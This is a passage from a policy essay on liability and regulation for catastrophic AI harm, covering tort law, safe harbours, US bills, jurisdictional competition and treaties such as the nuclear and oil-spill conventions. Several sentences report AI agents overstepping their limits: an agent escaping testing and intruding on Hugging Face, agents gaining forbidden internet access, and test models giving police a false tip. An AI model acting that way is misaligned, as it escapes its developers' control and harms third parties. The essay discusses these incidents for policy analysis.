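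Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. AI agents can cause both kinds of harm. If an agent deletes one company's files, the developer can pay and the victim probably knows whom to sue, so liability should work fairly well. The case for regulation is stronger for the $100 billion disaster. The developer knows more about the risk than a regulator does, but it couldn't pay for the harm, so it has little financial reason to act on what it knows.

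### How much liability adds to a rule

In Shavell's 1983 model, a company subject to both regulation and liability takes the care that the rule requires or the care that the threat of damages makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. In his example, each company could cause harm of between $10,000 and $100,000, but the regulator cannot tell which companies are the most dangerous. Under regulation alone, it would require each company to spend $86.12 on care, the right amount for a company that could cause the average harm of $55,000.

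If companies are also liable, have $80,000 in assets and are sued 90 percent of the time when they cause harm, the best rule requires them to spend only $70 on safety. Companies that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm spend more than $70 anyway, to avoid damages. But if companies have $60,000 and are sued only half the time, the best requirement is again $86.12, and liability adds no benefit.

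An AI developer with $10 billion in assets loses the same amount whether its agents cause $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so ordinary liability gives it no extra reason to guard against the larger loss. A regulator could therefore rely on liability to make up for a lenient rule on ordinary accidents, but not for a lenient one on disasters.

### Whether tort law should be a supplement or the centrepiece

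Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" in governing the most advanced AI, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They would keep liability even if regulation were strong. Courts can judge a new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. The threat of damages also gives companies another reason to obey rules that regulators have trouble enforcing.

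Weil replied three months later that liability should come first. He expects regulators, who understand the technology less well than developers do, to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He argues that developers would probably follow the most clearly worthwhile rules anyway if they expected to pay for harm. He adds that regulators can require known precautions but have few ways to make companies look for new ones.

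He also rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model, because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but have no comparable rules for advanced AI. He attributes the idea of using the act as a model to van der Merwe and colleagues, but their article mentions it only as an example of a legislature changing ordinary tort law.

The disagreement is partly about facts. Weil relies on punitive damages after near misses to deal with the largest risks, and sees no strong reason to expect that disasters will come without warning or that the cheapest fixes will prevent only small accidents. The two sides also differ on how much rules can achieve while the science of AI safety is immature. The Hugging Face intrusion gives each side some support. It was the kind of warning Weil hopes for, but a simple rule requiring companies to investigate whenever an agent gains forbidden internet access might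 have prevented it.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether an agency could hire enough experts and resist pressure from the industry, and whether courts could develop the law quickly enough. Because courts may be slow, Weil wants a legislature to set clear liability rules in advance and to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough capital to do without it could not release its model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. Both sides therefore need new laws, and neither can assume that the legislature will pass the version it wants.

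Weil also leaves some problems to regulation. A developer may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, no matter how much liability it faces, so Weil would consider security rules and direct government help.

Ramakrishnan, a co-author of the 2024 article, has since added another argument for regulation. A developer that has caused a disaster may wait years for a judgment that will bankrupt it. In the meantime, it has little left to lose and may release a risky product that could earn enough to save it. Suppose the developer with $10 billion expects to lose everything, but a hasty release has a 1-in-10 chance of earning enough to pay its debts and keep it in business. Its owners gain from trying, even if the release could cause another disaster. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence may discourage this somewhat more than strict liability, because a jury might hold the later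 recklessness against the company.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had no such evaluators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. Few executives could pay $100 billion, but the threat of losing their own money might make them more careful even when their company is close to bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough, and concludes that officials or independent experts must be able to check developers' work before harm occurs.

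### What breaking or following a rule proves

Regulation can make lawsuits easier to win. If a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. Suppose victims would have a 50 percent chance of proving that a developer was negligent in not taking the $60 million precaution. A developer that could pay the full loss expects damages of $50 million a year, so it declines the precaution. If a rule requiring the precaution raised the victims' chance to 90 percent, expected damages would be $90 million, and the developer would buy the precaution even without inspections.

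Voluntary standards can have a similar effect. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts consider what is reasonable, not merely what is common. Courts might therefore give weight to the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, even if many developers ignored it.

Breaking a safety rule is usually stronger evidence of negligence than following one is of reasonable care. Unless a legislature decides otherwise, a company can cite its compliance as evidence of care but can still be held liable. A legislature could make compliance a full defence, which would block the claim, or a partial defence, which would reduce the damages.

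Suppose a developer has taken the $60 million precaution because a rule requires it. Researchers then discover a technique that costs $4 million a year and halves the remaining 1-in-5,000 chance of disaster, which prevents $10 million of expected harm. The table shows whether the developer would buy the technique, assuming that the developer could pay the full loss and that courts would never consider a developer who used the technique careless. Damages are in millions of dollars a year.

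| Liability rule and effect of compliance | Expected damages without the technique | Expected damages with it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no effect | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Strict liability, damages halved | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Negligence, compliant developer loses half of cases | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Negligence, compliant developer loses 1 case in 10 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Full defence | 0 | 0 | No |

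With a full defence, the developer has no financial reason to do more than the rule requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that safety practices would therefore stop improving. The regulator could add the technique to the rule, but only after learning about it, and developers would have little reason to report a discovery that would raise their costs.

The case for a full defence is that courts make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activities, which is especially harmful when others receive much of the benefit. Suppose a deployment is worth $64 million a year to its developer and $30 million to other people. After buying the precaution, the developer makes $4 million a year. But if courts would wrongly find it careless in a quarter of cases, it expects to pay $5 million a year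 in damages, so it cancels the deployment. Society loses $14 million a year, the difference between $94 million of benefits and $80 million of costs.

A full defence would prevent that loss. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would use one in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others. Their argument is most convincing when regulators already know which precautions work. It is weaker for AI agents, because a rule that seems adequate this year may omit the most useful precaution discovered next year.

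### Safe harbours in return for disclosure or certification

A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions, so it can also persuade them to accept duties voluntarily. Haykel calls this the "carrot" and says companies might, for example, offer independent audits and public disclosure in return. In principle, a company that does not fear lawsuits can be more open about its failures.

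*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney, took a similar approach. The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, concerns AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Neither bill became law in 2025, and the RISE Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Illinois's SB 3444 covers the largest harms.

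| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Obtain certification from a private body | Protection from claims over customers' misuse |
| SB 813 (California) | Obtain certification from a private body | Protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage |
| RISE Act (federal) | Publish technical documentation | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the product |
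| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Publish safety and transparency reports | Immunity for the largest harms, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly |

A safe harbour is worth only as much to a company as the liability it removes. The developer with $10 billion expects to lose at most $10 million a year from the $100 billion disaster, so it would not spend $60 million a year to qualify for protection from that loss alone. It might spend that much if the safe harbour also covered ordinary claims that cost it $80 million a year. Certification could then lead the developer to guard against the disaster when liability alone would not. But victims of ordinary accidents would lose their compensation, and the developer would have less reason to prevent those accidents.

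A safe harbour with conditions that are easy to meet can remove a developer's incentive to take precautions without replacing it. Suppose the precaution in the worked example cost $5 million a year instead of $60 million. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer with $10 billion would pay for it, because it saves $8 million a year in expected damages. Under the Illinois bill, the developer could publish its reports, skip the precaution and owe nothing after a disaster, unless a court found that skipping it was reckless. The RISE Act would reduce the incentive to prevent disasters by less, because a professional usually stands between the AI and the person it might harm.

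### Federal policy in autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. But on 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. The demand came after Anthropic revealed that models it was testing had given the police a false tip.

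Critics reply that existing law may not reach what agents do. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." One reason is that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Ramakrishnan also describes a gap in tort law. If a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, the company may spend heavily on investigating the intrusion and protecting itself, yet have no tort claim for those costs. He suggests that courts could use the hacking law to define a new duty of care for developers. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be seriously unlawful for a human.

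The administration and Weil both put liability ahead of regulation, but Weil's case depends on new laws, including stricter liability, larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Existing law has none of these for catastrophic AI risks, so relying on it would give the developer that has $10 billion little more reason to buy the precaution than before.

Senators were negotiating a bill that would combine a legal duty with direct regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would require developers of the most capable models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were leading the talks with Amy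 Klobuchar, a Democrat, and had not published a text by mid-September.

The power to block a release could influence even a developer unable to pay for a disaster. If a deployment were worth $150 million a year, its developer would rather spend $60 million on the precaution than lose the deployment. The duty of care would help most if victims could sue over a breach, or at least use it as evidence of negligence. The blocking power matters more for the largest losses, but it would work only if the government could tell which models were unsafe. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on them.

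## Competition between jurisdictions to offer lenient liability law

A developer that dislikes one country's liability law may be able to move to another country, and a government that wants AI companies may weaken its law to attract them. If other governments respond by weakening theirs, the result is a race to the bottom. How likely this is depends largely on which country's law applies when an agent causes harm abroad.

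### A model of the race

Suppose the harm in the worked example falls equally on two countries. Each country then expects $50 million of harm a year if the industry doesn't take the precaution, and $10 million if it does. Hosting the industry is worth $100 million a year in jobs and taxes, which the countries share equally if their laws are the same. Each country either makes developers strictly liable or exempts them from liability.

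In this example, the host country's law governs all the harm, including harm abroad, and developers have enough money or insurance to pay for it. Developers take the precaution where they are strictly liable. If only one country is lenient, they all move there. The table shows each country's annual gain in millions of dollars.

| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 40, B 40 | A −50, B 50 |
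| A is lenient | A 50, B −50 | A 0, B 0 |

If both countries are strict, each gets half of the $100 million industry and suffers $10 million of harm, for a net gain of $40 million. If only one is lenient, it gets the whole industry and suffers $50 million of harm, while its neighbour suffers the same harm and gets nothing. Each country does better by being lenient whatever the other does, so both end up with a net gain of zero, although both would be better off if both were strict. The table leaves out the cost of the precaution. If each country bore half of that cost, two strict countries would gain $10 million each, which is still more than if both were lenient.

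A country's incentive to weaken its liability law depends on how much hosting is worth. If hosting were worth only $60 million, two strict countries would gain $20 million each, and a country that weakened its law alone would gain $10 million, so neither would have a reason to go first. With two countries, hosting must be worth more than $80 million before either gains by weakening its law alone. With ten countries sharing the harm equally, anything above about $9 million is enough, because the lenient country suffers only a tenth of the extra harm it causes. AI agents can act anywhere with an internet connection, so the harm they cause may be spread very widely.

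Developers also need a reason to move. A strictly liable developer that could pay for the whole loss would spend $60 million on the precaution and expect to pay $20 million in damages, so it would save $80 million a year by leaving. The developer with $10 billion in assets would save at most $10 million if it had no insurance, but about $80 million if the law made it buy full insurance. The reforms that would make a developer take rare disasters seriously are therefore also the most likely to drive it abroad.

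### When the law of the place of harm applies

If each country's law governs the harm that people suffer there, a developer owes the same damages wherever it has its headquarters. A country therefore can't attract developers by adopting a lenient law, which would only leave its own residents without compensation.

This removes the motive for a race, but one country's leniency can still increase the danger to others. If only one of the two countries is strict, the developer pays for half the harm. The precaution then saves it $40 million a year but costs $60 million, so the developer doesn't take it. People in the strict country can still claim damages, but a disaster is five times as likely as with the precaution. The developer would take the precaution only if strict countries accounted for at least three-quarters of the harm. If the precaution cost $5 million, one-sixteenth would be enough.

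The rule can also make the law stricter. A country with many potential victims and no AI developers would receive damages from abroad while bearing little of the cost of a strict law. Richard Neely, a judge on West Virginia's highest court, wrote in the 1980s that he would keep redistributing wealth from out-of-state companies to injured local people as long as he was allowed to. Such a court may impose more liability than it would if local companies were paying, and its residents may then face higher prices or lose access to some products.

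### Which law courts apply

Under the European Union's Rome II regulation of 2007, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a tort claim, even if the company acted elsewhere. For defective products, courts usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. If the company could not reasonably have foreseen sales in that country, the law of the company's own country applies. The product rule is hard to apply to an agent that escapes during testing, because nobody has put it on sale anywhere.

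Rome II gives the host country's rules a small role. A court judging a company's conduct must take account of the safety rules in force where the company acted. A developer could therefore cite its compliance with a lenient country's rules as evidence of care, even when stricter law governs the claim.

US states differ in how they choose which state's law governs an injury claim. Some automatically apply the law of the place of injury. Many others apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, and in injury cases they usually start from the place of injury. A developer that moved from California to Nevada would therefore seldom escape Texas law if its agent injured someone in Texas. The choice of law for punitive damages is less settled, and some courts apply the law of the state where the company made the relevant decisions, which is often its home state.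 If courts did so for AI, states could compete for developers by restricting the punitive damages that Weil wants courts to impose after near misses.

It can also be hard to determine where digital harm occurred. If an agent wipes the records of a German bank that keeps its data in Ireland, the damage could plausibly have occurred in either country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and which law they should apply.

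### Suing a foreign developer and collecting the money

Even a strict law is of little use if local courts cannot hear the case. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's machine injured a New Jersey worker's hand. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the company, because it sold through an American distributor and had not aimed its business at New Jersey. Large developers that sell subscriptions in every state are much easier to sue. Suing is harder when an agent harms people in a place where its developer has no customers.

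A victim may find it easier to sue a local deployer than a foreign developer. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model anyone can download. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. However, the local company may be far too small to pay for a very large loss.

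A victim who wins in court must still find assets to collect. American states generally have to enforce each other's judgments, as do EU countries. Between other countries, enforcement often depends on the law where the company keeps its assets. An Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay for oil pollution, in a judgment eventually set at $9.5 billion, but the company had no significant assets in Ecuador. A US court ruled in 2014 that the claimants' lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud, and attempts to collect in other countries also failed. A judgment obtained without fraud might have been easier to enforce, but any claimant needs a foreign court's help when the company's assets are abroad.

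Punitive damages are especially hard to collect abroad. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed to enforce the compensatory part of a California judgment but not the punitive part. Even if an American court adopted Weil's proposal, a developer with all its assets in Germany might never pay the punitive damages.

In the worked example, suppose half of the $100 billion loss falls abroad and foreign victims can collect only 20 percent of what courts award them. A developer rich enough to pay everything would then expect to pay $60 billion, less than the $75 billion needed to justify the precaution. The developer would buy the precaution only if foreign victims could collect at least half of their losses.

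A host country can widen this gap by refusing to enforce foreign judgments against its companies. A 2010 United States law blocks enforcement of foreign defamation judgments unless they meet American standards for protecting speech or the foreign proceedings gave equivalent protection. If the United States passed a similar law for AI, a developer with assets only there would in practice answer only to American law, and the first version of the model would apply again.

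### Market access as leverage

A country can make foreign developers accept its law as a condition of selling there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would do this by barring foreign developers from deploying any AI system in the US unless they named a US agent to receive court papers. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that broke the rule.

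The legal agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but would not have to hold any money. Victims could claim from the deployer instead, but the deployer would have the same trouble collecting abroad if it then tried to recover the money from the developer. Requiring insurance from a company with assets in the United States would be a stronger condition. The European Union's new product liability directive partly addresses the problem by letting victims of a foreign manufacturer's product also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

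This leverage depends on the size of the market. If strict liability with full insurance costs a developer $80 million a year, the developer will accept it to keep a market that earns it $1 billion a year, but not one that earns $20 million. Small countries can gain leverage by acting together, as EU members do. But companies sometimes stay out of large markets too. Meta said in 2024 that it would not offer the European Union a model that handled both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

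A large market can also raise standards elsewhere. Companies sometimes follow the European Union's product rules worldwide because making a separate version for Europe would cost more, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Liability rules spread less automatically, because a developer can compensate Europeans without compensating anyone else. But a precaution such as monitoring an agent's actions often protects people everywhere. The European market alone could therefore lead developers to adopt cheap precautions worldwide, but they would adopt expensive ones only if more countries imposed strict liability.

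A country cannot pressure a developer by threatening to close a market where the developer earns nothing. For example, the threat would not work if an agent attacked the power grid of a country where its developer had never sold anything.

### Evidence from pollution and company law

Evidence from other industries shows that some companies choose their location partly to avoid regulation. *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) found that American counties subject to stricter air pollution rules attracted 26 to 45 percent fewer new plants in polluting industries than other counties did.

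The evidence on how governments respond to competition is mixed. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that American states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules in response to competitors when their own enforcement was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was more lenient. A race to the bottom would produce this pattern. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that states also responded to competitors when enforcing federal air, water and hazardous waste laws. But this response was not limited to states with stricter enforcement, so competition could raise enforcement as well as lower it.

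American company law matches the first version of the model more closely. A business can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs disputes between its shareholders and directors wherever the business operates. In 1985 Delaware's highest court held a company's directors liable for approving a sale too hastily. The next year Delaware let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most other states soon passed similar laws. Nevada went further in 2001 by protecting directors and officers unless they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing breach of the law.

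*What Happens in Nevada?* (Barzuza and Smith, 2014) found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30 to 40 percent more likely to publish accounts they later had to correct. The state's lenient law may have attracted unreliable companies rather than made companies unreliable, but either effect would be a concern.

Other research suggests that competition can improve company law. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines, 2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2004) found that the advantage was limited to small companies and disappeared after 1996.

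These results apply only partly to AI. Investors can pay less for shares in a company with lenient rules, which gives its managers some reason to choose better rules. People harmed by a stranger's AI agent have no such influence, so if the host's law applied, competition would probably be more damaging for AI than it has been in company law. But in injury cases, courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, which leaves states less to compete over.

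### Whether a race has begun over AI

In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Commission cited a lack of agreement on the proposal, and the timing does not prove that competition for AI companies was the reason instead. The European Union has meanwhile kept its new product liability directive, which makes claims over defective software easier.

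Competitiveness is a weaker argument against strict liability than against rules on how companies train models. A training rule applies where the developer works, so the developer can escape it by moving. European liability law applies to a developer's products in Europe whether the developer is American or French. A European developer that sells mostly in Europe would still pay more than an American rival that sells mostly outside it, but moving its headquarters would not change that.

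Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, warned that it would drive AI companies out of the state. The bill would have applied to developers doing business in California wherever they were based, so moving their headquarters would not have been enough to avoid it. California has since passed a safety and transparency law and AB 316, which stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Access to local staff and investors may matter more to them than modest differences in law, but nobody has tested this with an insurance requirement costing tens of millions of dollars a year.

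Rhode Island's SB 358 would expand AI developers' liability, while Illinois's SB 3444 would shield them from liability for the largest harms. Under the usual choice-of-law rules, the Illinois bill would mostly reduce the rights of people harmed in Illinois, so it would give developers little reason to move there. Industry lobbying therefore explains the bill better than competition between states to attract developers does.

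### The proposed federal override of state law

Congress could end competition between states by setting one national rule. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Its findings cite international competitiveness as one reason for uniform federal oversight. The sponsors also argued, in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI risks cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough."

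The draft would keep most existing liability law. It preserves remedies under state common law (law developed by judges), which include product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It also preserves general laws and laws on what happens after a model is deployed. Victims in the worked example could still sue the developer for negligence, and courts could decide that developing advanced AI is abnormally dangerous.

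New state statutes would be less secure because they are not common law. For example, the Future of Life Institute's model bill makes developers of the most capable models strictly liable. A developer could argue that such a statute regulates development, which the draft defines to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. A state could reply that the statute concerns harm after deployment, but that reply would not work for an agent that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did before the intrusion on Hugging Face. The override might therefore block new strict liability statutes in a case where product liability is also weak.

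Critics object to limiting what states can do. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The group argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the distinction between development and deployment does not hold, because developers do all the core safety work. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had already opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in November 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

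The draft would also create one new protection from lawsuits, for the federally licensed auditors that large developers would have to hire. Victims of a catastrophe could sue these auditors only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and an auditor that followed the act and federal guidance could not be guilty of such misconduct. Few auditors would accept the work if one mistake could cost them $100 billion, but the protection would also cover the first $100 million of losses, which an auditor might be able to insure against. The main legal pressure on auditors to be careful would then be the threat of losing their licence.

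In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would override state requirements on only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. A state law that made developers pay for harm would probably survive, because liability is not among them. The bill keeps the auditors' protection and preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, but its section on state law does not mention common-law remedies.

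That omission could lead to disputes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The US Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones also blocked his common-law claims. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word. A developer could argue that a negligence claim over its failure to hire an outside auditor would impose a state requirement on a subject reserved for federal law. Victims would have a good counterargument, based on the exception for general laws.

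Other federal proposals could go further. The override in the Senate negotiators' draft might cover ordinary tort claims, but the negotiators had not published the text when Stan reported on it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also override some state laws. After AI safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

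## Treaties and shared compensation funds

Governments can agree on common liability rules instead of competing over them, and they have done so through treaties for dangerous industries such as nuclear power, oil shipping and spaceflight. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted general principles for hazardous activities that cause damage across borders.

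| | Nuclear conventions | Oil-spill conventions | Space Liability Convention | 2006 principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The plant's operator | The tanker's registered owner, then a fund | The state that launched the object | The operator, or another party chosen by national law |
| Standard | Strict | Strict | Strict on the ground, fault in space | Strict |
| Limit | Set by each country, usually above a minimum | About $119 million for the largest ships, up to $1 billion with the funds | None | None specified |
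| Courts | Usually where the accident happened | Where the damage happened | None; governments negotiate | National courts, open equally to foreigners |

### Nuclear accidents

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make a nuclear plant's operator liable for an accident even if it took every care. WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) describes their purpose as harmonising national laws and settling which court hears a claim and which law it applies. A German farmer harmed by an accident in France would therefore sue in France, but would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

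Nuclear operators' liability limits vary widely between countries. The amended Paris Convention requires operators to be liable for at least €700 million, and public money under a companion treaty raises the total to €1.5 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The agency's table of national limits, *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), lists no limit for German power plants, which must have €2.5 billion of financial cover. Mexico, a member of the Vienna Convention, has a limit of 100 million pesos, or roughly $5 million. Finland sets no limit for damage within the country but caps a power plant's liability for damage abroad at €1.2 billion.

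When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna treaty, and it paid nothing to the other European countries where fallout landed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, many countries concluded that the existing treaties would not protect them from an accident abroad. In 1988 a protocol linked the two systems. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which is open to any country with or without reactors, followed in 1997 but did not enter into force until 2015 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020).

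Under this convention, the country where the plant stands must make at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights available, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Special Drawing Rights are an international unit of account, and 300 million of them are worth about $400 million. If the damage is greater, all the members contribute public money to a shared fund. The British government expected this fund to provide about £120 million per accident, of which Britain would pay £6.6 million, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). If a country's own limit is below 600 million Special Drawing Rights, half of the shared fund is reserved for victims outside that country.

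In January 2026 the members agreed to stop charging countries that have no reactors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) puts the cost to the fund at about £4,000 and argues that the change will encourage more countries to join. The change takes effect only once all 12 members have ratified it. Countries that build reactors have another reason to join. The British government expected membership to protect companies in the nuclear supply chain from claims, because victims can sue only the operator.

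No accident has yet drawn on these international funds, so nobody knows how well they would work. They are too small for the worst cases, since the Fukushima disaster cost more than $90 billion. Limits this low would also give an AI developer little reason to be careful. The Paris minimum of €700 million was worth $789 million when the amendments were ratified, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*. If that were the most a developer could owe, the $60 million precaution in the worked example would save it about $630,000 a year. Without a treaty, the same precaution would save $8 million a year for a developer with $10 billion in assets.

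### Oil spills

The oil-spill system began after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and governments revised it in 1992. IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) sets out how it works. The tanker's registered owner is strictly liable, up to a limit of about $6 million for a small ship and $119 million for the largest. The owner loses this limit only if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result. Victims sue in the country where they suffered the damage, and can claim directly from the owner's insurer.

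A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must be insured and have a certificate on board to prove it. Member countries require the certificate from every such tanker that uses their ports, including ships registered in countries that never joined. A shipowner that wants to deliver oil to a member country therefore can't avoid the insurance requirement by registering in a lenient country.

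If the owner's money runs out, an international fund pays the rest, up to a total of about $270 million. Countries that join a supplementary fund, which has never had to pay, are covered up to about $1 billion. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in member countries. The funds had paid £823 million by the end of 2025, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and had been involved in more than 150 incidents since 1978.

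The main fund has paid victims who would have recovered little or nothing through ordinary liability. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* sank off Tobago and spilled over 4,600 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still don't know who owned it. By the end of 2025 the fund had paid about $6.5 million for the spill. After a small tanker, the *Princess Empress*, sank in the Philippines in 2023, the fund paid about $41 million on claims that came mostly from the fishing industry. The owner's liability was limited to about $6 million, although insurers of small tankers have voluntarily agreed to reimburse the fund for up to about $27 million per spill.

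The system deals less well with very large losses. The *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, when the fund's limit was about €172 million, and Spanish courts later put the losses at more than €1.5 billion. The contributions also do little to prevent spills. For 2024, companies paid about 4 pence per tonne of oil they received, whether they had hired a well-maintained tanker or a rusting one. Large spills have become much rarer since the 1970s, but governments also imposed stricter rules on ship design over that period, including a requirement for double hulls.

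### Satellites and the liability of states

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes governments liable instead of companies. If a satellite damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the state that launched it must pay, regardless of fault and without limit. A state is also liable for private launches from its territory. The victim's government makes the claim through diplomatic channels. If the two governments can't settle within a year, either may ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

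Canada made the only formal claim so far. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite *Cosmos 954*, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and claimed about C$6 million of it. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered about a fifth of what it had spent, without going to court.

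Countries had little to lose by joining the 1972 Space Liability Convention. Only a handful could launch satellites, serious damage on the ground seemed unlikely, and the other countries gained protection without giving anything up. Unlimited liability for AI would be a much larger commitment, but it could make a government more careful. Suppose half the harm in the worked example falls abroad. The precaution then prevents $40 million of expected harm a year at home, so a government that ignores harm to foreigners would not think it worth the $60 million cost. If the government also had to pay for the harm abroad, the precaution would be worth $80 million to it, and it would have reason to make developers take it. A government can also pay for a disaster that would bankrupt a company. American law already passes some of the cost of space accidents back to private launch companies by requiring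 them to insure against third-party claims.

Without a special treaty, states are rarely liable for what private companies do. Under general international law, a state is responsible for a company's conduct if it directed or controlled it, and may also be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to its neighbours. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for damage caused by fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia, but Canada had agreed to the arbitration. A country harmed by an American or Chinese AI agent could not force that agent's government to arbitrate, and would have to show that the government had failed to supervise its developers properly.

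The International Law Commission's 2006 principles are meant to fill this gap through national law. Under them, each state should make operators pay for cross-border damage without proof of fault, require them to have insurance or other financial security, and give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens. If these measures don't provide enough compensation, the state should ensure more money is available. The principles are a good outline for AI, but they aren't binding, so no country had to decide whether to join. They also concern activities whose physical effects make them dangerous, which would probably exclude an agent that empties bank accounts.

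### Treaties that failed or took decades

Most attempts to create broader liability treaties have failed. The Lugano Convention of 1993 would have imposed strict liability for environmental damage from a wide range of dangerous activities. Nine European countries signed it, but none ratified it. In 2003, after cyanide from a Romanian gold mine had poisoned rivers in Hungary and beyond, 24 countries signed a protocol on industrial accidents that affect shared waters, but only Hungary ratified it.

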